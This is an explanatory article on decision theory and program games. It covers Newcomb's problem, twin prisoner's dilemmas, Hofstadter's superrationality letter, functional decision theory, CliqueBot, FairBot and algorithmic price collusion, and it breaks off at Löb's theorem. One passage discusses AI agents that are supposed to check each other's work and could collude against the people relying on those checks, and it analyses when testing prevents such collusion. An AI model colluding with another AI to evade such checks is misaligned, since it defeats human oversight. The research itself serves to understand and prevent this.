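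In Newcomb's problem, you get the million only if a predictor expects you to leave the thousand. Lewis shows in steps how this condition matches the one in the prisoner's dilemma. The prediction need not come before your choice, so long as your choice can't affect it. Nobody has to believe the prediction either, because a machine could run a process that would justify one and release the money based on the result. The ideal process is to put a replica of you in the same situation and see whether it takes its thousand, and for most prisoners the most readily available replica is the other prisoner.

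The payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0 have the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Defecting adds 1 to a player's own score, like the thousand dollars, and cooperating adds 2 to the other player's score, like the million. Some philosophers still dispute that the two problems are equivalent, because a predictor only makes a forecast, while the other prisoner makes a choice.

### Three ways to reason about a twin

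Lewis thought it rational to defect no matter how alike the players are or how certain they are of deciding alike. He argued that defecting earns one point more whichever move the other copy makes, and that nothing you do affects that move. Defenders of this argument know that two copies who follow it get 1 each. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that players who cooperate with their twins fare better, but in *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018) he treats the game as a standard example of a situation where being irrational would benefit you.

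A causal reasoner can be sure that its twin will make the same move and still ignore this when comparing its options. It chooses as if its move gave no information about the twin's, even though it does.

An evidential reasoner drops the assumption. It expects a payoff of 2 given that it cooperates, because its twin cooperates too, and 1 given that it defects. It therefore cooperates, and it doesn't need to know why the moves match.

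Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw*, thinks the link between doubles is stronger than evidence. He imagines a universe with two matching halves and a double of himself in the other half. If he wants a bird killed over there, he only has to throw a stone at the matching bird here. He calls this "quasi-causing" the other death, and considers it just as good as true causation for ensuring that things get done.

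In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should choose the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, counting every place where that procedure runs. A copy that follows this rule considers only two cases, one in which both copies cooperate and one in which both defect. It cooperates because it gets 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. To reason this way, it has to give up the absent-agent assumption, because its model of the world must contain its own procedure.

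The table compares the three calculations, with q for the probability that the causal reasoner gives to its twin cooperating:

| Reasoner | What changes along with the agent's move | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Nothing in the other room | 2q | 1 + 2q |
| Evidential | What the agent expects in the other room | 2 | 1 |
| Functional | The procedure's output in both rooms | 2 | 1 |

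### Players who are only similar

Suppose the other player isn't an exact copy but makes the same move as you with probability p, whichever move you make. If you cooperate, you get 2 when the moves match and 0 when they don't, which averages 2p. If you defect, you get 1 when they match and 3 when they don't, which averages p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p. The evidential reasoner cooperates when 2p > 3 − 2p, or p > 3/4.

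By Lewis's general formula, the replica's reliability must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. With his prizes of a thousand and a million, the threshold is 50.05%, as in Newcomb's problem, so even a poor replica is good enough. Here r is one half, so the reliability must exceed 75%.

If the chance of a match depends on its own move, an evidential reasoner cooperates only when the average of the two chances passes the threshold. Even very similar players can fall short. Two programs that independently cooperate with a known probability of 0.9 make the same move 82% of the time. But each program cooperates 90% of the time whatever the other does, so the chance of a match is 90% for a player that cooperates and 10% for one that defects. The average is one half, which is below the threshold, so the evidential reasoner defects.

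A functional reasoner estimates the probability that the other player runs the same procedure. Cooperating earns one point more than defecting if the other player does, and one point less if the other player's move is unrelated. So the reasoner cooperates when that probability is above one half. This agrees with the evidential threshold as long as moves match only because of a shared procedure or by coincidence. An unrelated player's move matches half the time on average, so a 50% chance of a shared procedure gives a 75% chance that the moves match, which is the evidential threshold.

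The two theories differ when the players' choices match for some reason other than running the same program. Suppose two siblings may share a gene that inclines people to cooperate. An evidential reasoner treats its own cooperation as evidence that its sibling probably has the gene too. A functional reasoner ignores this evidence, just as it would ignore the parasite in the toxoplasmosis problem.

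### Hofstadter's letter

In 1983 the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends (Hofstadter, 1985, *Sanity and Survival*). He sent each a letter asking for a single answer, C to cooperate or D to defect, which he would play against the answers of the other nineteen. The magazine *Scientific American* would pay the winnings. Two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player would therefore receive $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. He told the players to aim for as much money as possible for themselves, without consulting anyone.

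Hofstadter hoped that all twenty players would cooperate. He reasoned that if logic determines the answer, it must be the same for everyone, just as two children in different states who divide 507 by 13 both get 39. Rational players will therefore all cooperate and get $57 each, or all defect and get $19 each, so they should cooperate. He calls players superrational if they reason this way and rely on one another to do so. The argument still applies if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes on your desk. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 will now expect the other children to have written 39, even though her correction has no effect on what they wrote.

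Fourteen people defected and received $43 each, while the six cooperators received $15 each. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the choice and wanted to cooperate, but decided he might as well treat the other answers as fixed. Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's argument. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He then treated that number as fixed and defected. Even the cooperators, by Hofstadter's account, cooperated for the wrong reasons. Chris Morgan tossed a coin, and Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

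The result shows that these twenty people were not superrational, so cooperating with them was a poor choice even by Hofstadter's own reasoning. Suppose that k of the other nineteen players would choose whatever you choose, for the same reasons, and that the rest defect. Cooperating then earns you 3k dollars and defecting earns you 19, so cooperating pays more only if k is at least seven. If the rest cooperate instead, k must be at least ten. Hofstadter writes that the argument eluded nearly everyone. He later wished he had included a paragraph stressing how rational the players were. Without it, the letter was a weak test of what people do when they believe they are alike.

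Similarity between players can also undermine cooperation. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented a game in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who didn't push get nothing. Suspecting that one person might waver makes you waver a little. If the others are like you, they are all wavering too, which gives you a much stronger reason to push. Hofstadter calls this reverberant doubt and notes that quick thinkers may succumb to it sooner than slow ones.

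### What if the procedure had a different output?

Yudkowsky and Soares write functional decision theory as a small change to causal decision theory. With V for the payoff, the two rules are

Causal: choose the a that maximises E[ V | do(my action = a) ]

Functional: choose the a that maximises E[ V | do(my procedure's output = a) ]

Both rules change one variable in a model of the world and follow the consequences. The functional rule changes a variable that stands for a mathematical fact. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both work out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but both displays depend on the same sum, a relationship they call subjunctive dependence. But if both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, and buying a green one here would not change the colour of the other.

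Because of this distinction, a functional agent takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has modelled its procedure, and pets the kitten in the toxoplasmosis problem, where the parasite has not modelled it. It therefore gets the better result in both problems that Everitt and colleagues raised against the older theories. Levinstein and Soares defended the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020).

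The functional rule's do(…) is difficult to define because a deterministic procedure has only one logically possible output for a given input. If it outputs "cooperate", then asking what would happen if it output "defect" is like asking what would happen if 6,288 + 1,048 were 7,337 instead of 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no general definition of such a supposition, so they assume the agent comes with a graph showing what depends on its output. Researchers can infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares call finding an equivalent method for non-causal dependencies "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory.

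The ordinary "if … then" of logic doesn't give an agent a reliable way to evaluate actions it won't take, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent searches for proofs about what each choice would earn, and takes the $5 if it can prove that this earns more. If it takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true because it doesn't take the $10. Given enough time, the agent finds a valid proof of this kind and takes the $5.

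### Schwarz's objections and the replies

Schwarz refereed an earlier version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms. Some concern the choices a functional agent would make. Suppose a blackmailer who predicts people very well demands $1 to keep a secret that would ruin the agent. The agent may refuse, because people who refuse seldom face blackmail. Schwarz finds this insane, since the agent is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be, but he admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

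One reader replied that the answer depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. This is true in Yudkowsky and Soares's own example, where the blackmailer demands $1,000 and the secret would cost the agent $1,000,000 if exposed. Their agent refuses only if the blackmailer has less than a 0.1% chance of targeting someone who would refuse. Schwarz answered that the agent would still refuse to pay $1 to a sufficiently accurate blackmailer.

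*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a harsher example. You see a bomb in the left-hand box, and taking the right-hand box costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected you to go right. An agent that follows functional decision theory goes left because agents who would go left almost never find a bomb, and it burns to death.

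Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that functional agents end up with more. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one counts. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do better, and someone could always set out to punish functional agents. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do. But they have no precise definition of fairness, and copies make it hard to find one. They imagine a game in which anyone who acts like a copy of a certain functional agent is punished. That agent always loses, even though the outcome depends only on actions.

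Schwarz adds a case in which you share a decision procedure with your father. You would be miserable with children, but you have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, so it recommends having them, even though you will be miserable. Readers objected that either the father's existence didn't depend on his choice, so it wasn't the same as yours, or it did, and the same puzzle arises for every earlier generation. Schwarz answers that you only need reason to believe he faced the same choice. This reply exposes a gap in the theory, which has no agreed test for when two decisions are similar enough to count as one.

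He also doubts that cooperation requires a new decision theory, because an agent that cares about its twin will cooperate for causal reasons. With the payoffs used here, cooperating loses you 1 point and gives the other player 2, so it becomes the dominant move once you value the other's points at more than half your own. A reader objected that this changes the agent's goals to make up for a faulty strategy. The caring agent also cooperates with a stranger who is certain to defect, while a selfish functional agent cooperates only if enough of the other player's behaviour depends on its own procedure.

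Schwarz's most technical objection is to supposing that a cooperating procedure outputs "defect", which is impossible. Mathematicians also suppose false things when they prove a statement by contradiction, but they accept everything that follows, including the contradiction. By that standard, if the procedure had output "defect", the twin would have both defected and cooperated. Schwarz suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who defects here" instead, which is at least possible.

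Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason sensibly about open conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be impossible. They also argue that causal decision theory has the same problem, because a deterministic agent can take only one action. Schwarz denies that causal decision theory has this problem. He holds that a causal reasoner who imagines taking one box imagines a world in which its decision function has that output, and that nothing about such a world is impossible.

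There may be a way around the problem for exact copies. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog renewed the criticism in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), and a reader on the forum LessWrong replied with a deduction. Suppose you are in a red room and your twin is in a blue one, and your twin's code is in a language identical to yours except that capital and small letters are swapped. Assume that your procedure cooperates. The computation stays valid if "red" and "blue" are swapped throughout, and translating the code changes nothing, so your twin also cooperates. The same steps show that if you defect, your twin defects. This derives the link between your choices instead of assuming it. But the deduction relies on logical "if … then", so it works only until the agent can prove what it will do, after which the problem of the $5 bill returns.

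The discussion also produced a case that Schwarz finds perplexing for his own side. Three pilots with the same data control a plane by majority vote, and each can vote to carry on or to divert. There is a tiny chance that one of them is impaired, in which case diverting would be safer. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which suggests that one of them is impaired. It therefore seems that pilots who reason causally should each vote to divert, so a healthy crew would never reach its destination. Pilots who reason evidentially should vote to carry on.

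### When two players run the same procedure

MacAskill points out that a predictor can do well without running anything like your procedure, for example by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. A functional agent should then take both boxes, although the case for taking one never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. He also doubts that there is any fact about which procedure a physical system runs. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and the reverse. It computes something different from ours if the sign means "negative" there, but runs the same procedure in a different notation if the sign means "positive". A reader on LessWrong answered that the notation doesn't matter, because you can still work out one calculator's output from the other's.

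That answer works for exact translations, but most twins are only similar. Bentham's Bulldog asks what could determine how a similar procedure would have behaved if yours had done something impossible. If the answer is whatever you would expect after learning your own output, the theory becomes a form of evidential decision theory, and genes and parasites affect its recommendations. If it is something else, nobody has said what. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent's "logical control" over similar agents should fall sharply as the agents become less alike, but they leave open how that would work.

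*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* separates this problem from the disputes over bomb and blackmail cases. It treats functional decision theory as a promise to do whatever one would have committed to in advance, and leaves the question of similar agents to ordinary decision theory. In the twin game, the timing of the commitment matters. A causal reasoner already separated from its twin sees no gain in committing to cooperate, because it cannot affect the twin's move. If it could rewrite its program before being copied, the change would cause both moves, so it would choose to cooperate for purely causal reasons.

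## Programs that match or simulate each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and then picks a move for that player. Even a purely causal reasoner can have a motive to cooperate in such a game, because its choice of program can change what the other programs do.

The two players submit programs p₁ and p₂. The first player's move is p₁(p₂), the output of p₁ when it receives the code of p₂, and the second player's move is p₂(p₁). The payoffs are those of the original game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Some programs never finish running, so the definition needs a rule for them. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) either admits only programs that are sure to finish or assigns a default move, such as defection, to programs that don't finish.

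Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds whose AI managers have public code, perhaps because donors demand it. Each fund has $10,000 to give away. Each values a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. If neither cares about the other's town, both will spend at home and get 30,000 units each, but they would get 40,000 each if both gave to the climate. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the public code may allow the funds to cooperate.

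### A program that cooperates only with its copies

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, compares two texts:

```
if opponent_code == my_code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The rules of the game can give the program its own code. If they don't, the programmer can write a quine, a program that reproduces its own text.

If both players submit CliqueBot, each program finds that the other's text is identical to its own, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. If the first player submits anything else, the second player's CliqueBot finds a difference and defects, so the first player gets at most 1. The same holds for the second player, so the two CliqueBots are in equilibrium.

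The idea behind CliqueBot is about as old as Hofstadter's letter. Preston McAfee described the program in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988, Ariel Rubinstein in a 1998 book on bounded rationality, and Moshe Tennenholtz in a 2004 paper that introduced the term "program equilibrium". *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces CliqueBot through all four works. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld said he didn't know whether superrationality had inspired the earliest of them. CliqueBot does no superrational reasoning, since its programmer has written in the answer.

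Now suppose that one player adds a comment, a note to human readers that the computer ignores:

```
# This program is friendly to its copies.
if opponent_code == my_code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

This version cooperates with copies of itself, just as the original does. But when the two versions play each other, their code differs by one line, so both defect and each player gets 1. Adding a space or writing "if the programs differ, defect; else cooperate" has the same effect. The two charitable funds could hardly use CliqueBot, because each fund's AI might need different code for its own causes.

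CliqueBot also defects against a program that always cooperates, even though a copy of CliqueBot would make the same move against it. This is because CliqueBot responds to the text of its opponent's code. The assumption that only an agent's actions matter therefore fails more completely here than in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor that reads the agent's policy responds to the probabilities of its actions.

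Oesterheld and other researchers have looked for programs that respond to behaviour instead of text, but that is hard to define precisely. Filan pointed out that two differently worded CliqueBots do behave differently, since each cooperates with its own copies and defects against the other's. Oesterheld admitted that "robust" program equilibrium, unlike Nash equilibrium, has no formal definition.

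Looser forms of text matching can be worse than CliqueBot. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz showed that the same method works in many games besides the prisoner's dilemma. He proved a folk theorem, a type of result, best known from repeated games, about which payoffs the players can sustain. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a version in which a program equilibrium can produce a set of payoffs exactly when two conditions hold. The players must be able to reach those payoffs by independently choosing their moves or the probabilities of their moves. Each player must also get at least its minimax value, the lowest payoff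 to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible.

In the prisoner's dilemma the minimax value is 1, because a player whose opponent always defects can still get 1 by defecting. The players can sustain an agreement that gives both of them more than 1 by submitting the same program, which plays its part in the agreement if the opponent's code matches its own and defects otherwise.

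The agreement doesn't have to be fair. In an example Oesterheld gave Filan, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, and the second gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. The first player still has no reason to switch programs, since any other program would trigger defection and earn it at most 1. The second player could lower its cooperation rate to 50%, which would give the first player an average of 1. Below that rate, the first player would do better by switching.

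Mutual defection is an equilibrium too. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than submit the same program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that any equilibrium of the original game in which players don't randomize remains an equilibrium when they submit programs. Readable code therefore adds cooperative outcomes without removing mutual defection, and the players still have to settle on one outcome. If one submits the text for an even split and the other submits the text for the 60% deal, the texts don't match and both programs defect.

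### Running the opponent's program

Comments and spacing make no difference to a program that runs its opponent instead of comparing texts. The obvious version has one line:

```
return opponent(my_code)
```

A program can simulate its opponent's play against it and make the same move. It then cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. But when two of these programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on without end, so neither ever produces a move. The program would work if its player had to submit first, because the other player would see it and do best by submitting a program that cooperates.

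Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends the regress with a small random chance of cooperating outright. He calls the program ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is that chance:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    return opponent(my_code)
```

If ε = 0.05 and two of these programs play each other, each program in the chain of simulations has a 5% chance of ending it. The probability of exactly n simulations is 0.95ⁿ × 0.05, and the average is 0.95/0.05 = 19. About half of all chains contain 13 simulations or fewer, and about one in a hundred contains 90 or more. The last program in the chain cooperates without running a simulation, the program that ran it copies that move, and so on up to the real program. Both real programs therefore cooperate however long their chains are, and each player gets 2.

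Against a program that always defects, the grounded program cooperates 5% of the time and defects otherwise. It gets 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 on average, while the defector gets 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10. The defector can therefore exploit the grounded program slightly, but it gets far less than the 2 it could have had by cooperating.

Programs that cooperate only part of the time do no better. In this payoff table, a player's average payoff is 1, plus twice the probability that the other player cooperates, minus the probability that it cooperates itself. If an opponent cooperates with probability q, the grounded program cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95q, because the simulated opponent receives the same input as the real one and has the same chance of cooperating. The opponent's payoff is therefore

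1 + 2 × (0.05 + 0.95q) − q = 1.1 + 0.9q

This is highest at q = 1, where it equals 2. No program can do better against the grounded program than one that always cooperates with it, so two grounded programs are in equilibrium.

For other values of ε, the coefficient of q is 1 − 2ε, so cooperating is better as long as ε is below one half. This threshold is the same as tit-for-tat's in the repeated game, with 1 − ε in place of the discount factor. Oesterheld explains that the thresholds match because both strategies start by cooperating and then copy the opponent's last move, although the grounded program simulates the earlier rounds. He uses the same method to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for a single round.

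A smaller ε leaves less room for exploitation but takes more computing time. At ε = 0.01, a program that always defects gets only 1.02 against the grounded program, but two grounded programs need 99 simulations on average to reach each of their moves. The grounded program also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. And it can't reach mutual cooperation with CliqueBot, which defects because their texts differ.

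*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced another approach, in which a program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical when the opponent is a large neural network, because a program can run the network but may be unable to prove anything useful about its output.

### Three or more players

With three players, the natural extension is for each program to simulate both of the others unless it cooperates outright. At ε = 0.05, each program then starts 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 simulations on average. Each of those starts another 1.9, so the tenth level has about 613. Cooper and colleagues compare the result to a hydra. The whole process ends only if the first program stops at once or if both of its simulations end, so the probability h of ending satisfies

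h = ε + (1 − ε) · h²

The relevant solution is h = ε/(1 − ε), which is about 5% here. The program runs forever the other 95% of the time.

In some games, a program can sustain cooperation by simulating one randomly chosen player and copying its move. Suppose each of three players can either give 1 to everyone, including itself, or keep 2 for itself. Copying a random player works in this game if ε is at most one third. The program doesn't need to know who defected first, because defecting punishes all the other players. Copying fails when the punishment has to target whoever defected first. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, the first player can punish only by moving 3 units from one of the other players to the other. If it simulates the second player and sees a defection, it can't tell whether that player defected first or was reacting to a defection by the third.

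In their solution, each program first draws a random number T, as if picking a round in a repeated game. If T is zero, the program moves immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the players at earlier rounds and responds to the resulting history. It controls the random numbers given to the simulated programs, which keeps them at earlier rounds and stops the chain of simulations from going deeper than T. Many of the simulations are duplicates, so a program that stores its results can keep its expected running time finite.

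Cooper and colleagues prove that if these programs all see the same random numbers, they can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minimax value. The programs can also coordinate their random choices, which Tennenholtz's version doesn't allow. Without shared random numbers, they can't reach some of these payoffs.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the difference with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, unless both of them hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time, and is written so that each of the other programs, simulating it with separate random numbers, gets defection either in every simulated round or in none. Each of the others then detects the defection with probability 3/4, independently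 of the other. Both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, so the first pirate averages 10.75, more than the 10 it would get by cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, the first pirate still averages about 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that use their opponents only by running them need shared random numbers to sustain full cooperation among the pirates, provided the programs don't punish a rival by running forever. Shared numbers aren't necessary when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move, as in the prisoner's dilemma used here. Researchers don't yet know exactly which payoffs simulation can achieve in other games.

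### Does dualism survive one level up?

A defender of dualism can reply that the real players are the designers, whose only action is to submit a program and whose minds nobody reads. The table gives the average payoff to the designer of the program on the left, with ε = 0.05 for the grounded program:

| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against CliqueBot | Against grounded FairBot |
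|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Always defect | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.10 |
| Grounded FairBot | 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2 |

This is an ordinary game. Leaving aside designers who pick a program at random, it has three Nash equilibria: both submit a program that always defects, both submit CliqueBot, or both submit the grounded program. Conitzer and Oesterheld recommend the designers' viewpoint because it lets them analyse readable programs with standard tools.

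The reply is correct for designers who choose separately and in private. But Conitzer and Oesterheld concede that it "sidesteps" the question of how the agent itself should learn or reason. By the time CliqueBot moves, both programs have read each other's code, and defecting would earn one more point. CliqueBot cooperates only because its designer fixed its response in advance. A designer who wants a program that weighs its options has to decide how it should weigh them, which brings back the dispute between causal, evidential and functional reasoning. A causal reasoner would defect here, and any opponent that can work this out from its code has no reason to cooperate with it. So even a designer who reasons causally would not want to submit a causal reasoner. Conitzer and Oesterheld would like to see a learning system that discovers something like the grounded program on its own.

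The reply also assumes that the designers are independent. If two copies of one AI system write the programs, their submissions are likely to match, and it is no longer clear that either copy can treat the other's program as fixed. The designers then face the twin prisoner's dilemma, except that they choose programs instead of moves.

### Collusion against outsiders

Two players may cooperate at someone else's expense, as when sellers both keep their prices high and their customers pay more. By contrast, Oesterheld told Filan that trading firms have little reason to reveal how their programs work, because trading, like chess, is roughly a zero-sum game.

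Duclaux and colleagues, in work from November 2026, study how much the parties need to know about each other. Each program receives a set of probabilities over the programs its opponent might be, called a belief, instead of the opponent's full code. Their main concern is a pair of AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work. If each agent is tempted to report the other, but both would rather that neither reported than that both did, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual cooperation is collusion against the people who rely on the checks.

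They prove that such information makes no difference if both players have undetectable deviations, meaning that a player can always change its program's move without changing what the other program observes. As long as the players don't randomize over programs, they then get only the outcomes of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. For example, suppose an agent can test its partner only on a fixed list of inputs, and the partner can tell these tests from the real interaction. The partner can pass every test and still defect in the real interaction, so the tests can't support collusion.

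Duclaux and colleagues also ran an experiment with eight programs, including some that simulate their opponents and some that search for proofs about them. Each program's payoff was 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got −1. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1. A program cooperated only if it assigned a high enough probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with, and its caution level set this threshold. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common.

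Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When the signal described how the opponent behaves and the caution level was 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 when the signal described the program's text. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. Mutual defection was an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no simulated population above the threshold reached it.

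These thresholds apply to eight simple programs and would not carry over directly to neural networks. The results for some pairings also assume a particular answer to an open question about the length of certain proofs. If that assumption is wrong, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

Salcedo's *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (2016) models firms that commit to pricing algorithms for a time, discover each other's algorithms and can then revise their own. Salcedo finds that, within certain parameter ranges, the firms' joint profits always end up close to a monopolist's.

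*Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) shows how this can happen without communication. In the simplest case there are two sellers and two prices, and an algorithm is a rule for responding to the rival's price. A seller doesn't need the rival's code, because it can learn the rule by trying each price once. Suppose seller A's algorithm always charges the low price. With the payoffs used here, seller B gets 1 whether it always charges the low price too or matches A's price. But if B matches, then when A next revises its algorithm, its best response is to match too, starting from the high price, and both then get 2. B therefore prefers to match, so permanent low prices are not an equilibrium.

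In the one-shot program game, two programs that always defect are in equilibrium because neither designer can change the other's program. In Lamba and Zhuk's model, sellers take turns revising their algorithms, so one seller's algorithm influences what the other chooses next. Lamba and Zhuk find that when more than two prices are available, both sellers do better than under competition, and at least one eventually earns close to or more than a monopoly profit.

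This result assumes that each seller responds only to the rival's current algorithm. *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2026) also lets sellers respond to the whole history of past algorithms, using the same payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0. The outcome depends on β, the weight a seller puts on profits after the next revision. In their calculations, monopoly pricing is the only outcome at β = 0.4, but many outcomes are possible at β = 0.85, including competitive pricing. A seller that revises its algorithm five times a year and discounts the future at 5% a year has a β of about 0.99, so collusion is not inevitable for realistic sellers who can respond to history. Lamba and Zhuk still expect it, because the competitive equilibrium relies on long, irregular sequences of algorithms that they find unrealistic. They also criticise Salcedo's result because it holds only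 when revisions are extremely rare, and even a β of 0.1 would mean one revision every 180 years.

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reaches a different conclusion. It models designers choosing their algorithms' settings as a game, and finds that when they choose competitively, prices end up close to competitive levels. High prices require the designers to coordinate the settings, which the paper regards as explicit collusion. The two models differ in what designers can choose and when they can respond, so neither refutes the other. The paper also warns about internet platforms that distribute pricing algorithms to their sellers. This fits the logic of CliqueBot, because a shared supplier can get everyone to run compatible code.

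Field evidence shows that algorithms can raise prices, but it is less clear why. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, quoted by Lamba and Zhuk, found that where two German petrol stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted algorithmic pricing. That pattern suggests weaker competition, but it doesn't show that either station knew the other's code.

Outsiders such as regulators can also read code. According to *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026), regulators would probably detect collusion more easily with the full code, training data and price history than with prices alone, although code can be hard to obtain and interpret. As a compromise, the paper proposes that a regulator query a frozen pricing algorithm for the price it would charge in each market state, then map how prices would move between states. Such an audit can reveal a threat to punish price cuts even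 if no seller has ever cut its price.

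## Programs that prove how the other will act

A program can also predict its opponent without running it, by proving a statement about the opponent's code. The best-known program of this kind is FairBot:

```
if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with me:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* builds on a version that Vladimir Slepnev posted on LessWrong in 2010 as cousin_it. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so Peano Arithmetic can express statements such as "this program cooperates with that one" and "this statement has a proof".

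FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it finds a short proof that the program will cooperate. If Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot finds no such proof for a program that always defects, so it defects. Under the same assumption, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates while its opponent defects.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do. All of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science students and faculty,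 and about 95% predicted defection after five minutes of discussion. People usually reason that a proof of cooperation would have to show that the first program proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on, which no finite proof could do. But a finite proof can avoid this regress by referring to itself.

### Löb's theorem

Write □p for the statement that p has a proof in Peano Arithmetic. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is:

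If Peano Arithmetic proves □p → p, then Peano Arithmetic proves p.

In words, if Peano Arithmetic can prove that p is true whenever p is provable, then it can prove p. Most mathematicians believe that whatever Peano Arithmetic proves is true, so they accept □p → p for every p. But by Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can prove □p → p only for statements p that it can prove anyway. If p is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □p → p amounts to the claim that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Peano Arithmetic therefore can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

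The usual proof of Löb's theorem starts with a statement Ψ that is provably equivalent to □Ψ → p, or "if this statement has a proof, then p". Logicians can build such a statement with the same trick that lets a program print its own code. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Ψ has a proof.
2. Since Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → p, there is also a proof of □Ψ → p.
3. There is a proof of □Ψ as well, because Peano Arithmetic can check a proof of Ψ and confirm that it is one.
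4. Joining these two proofs gives a proof of p.
5. By the theorem's condition, □p → p, so p is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 show that if Ψ has a proof, then p. That is Ψ itself, so Peano Arithmetic has now proved Ψ.
7. Since Ψ has a proof, Peano Arithmetic can prove □Ψ, and p follows from step 6.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

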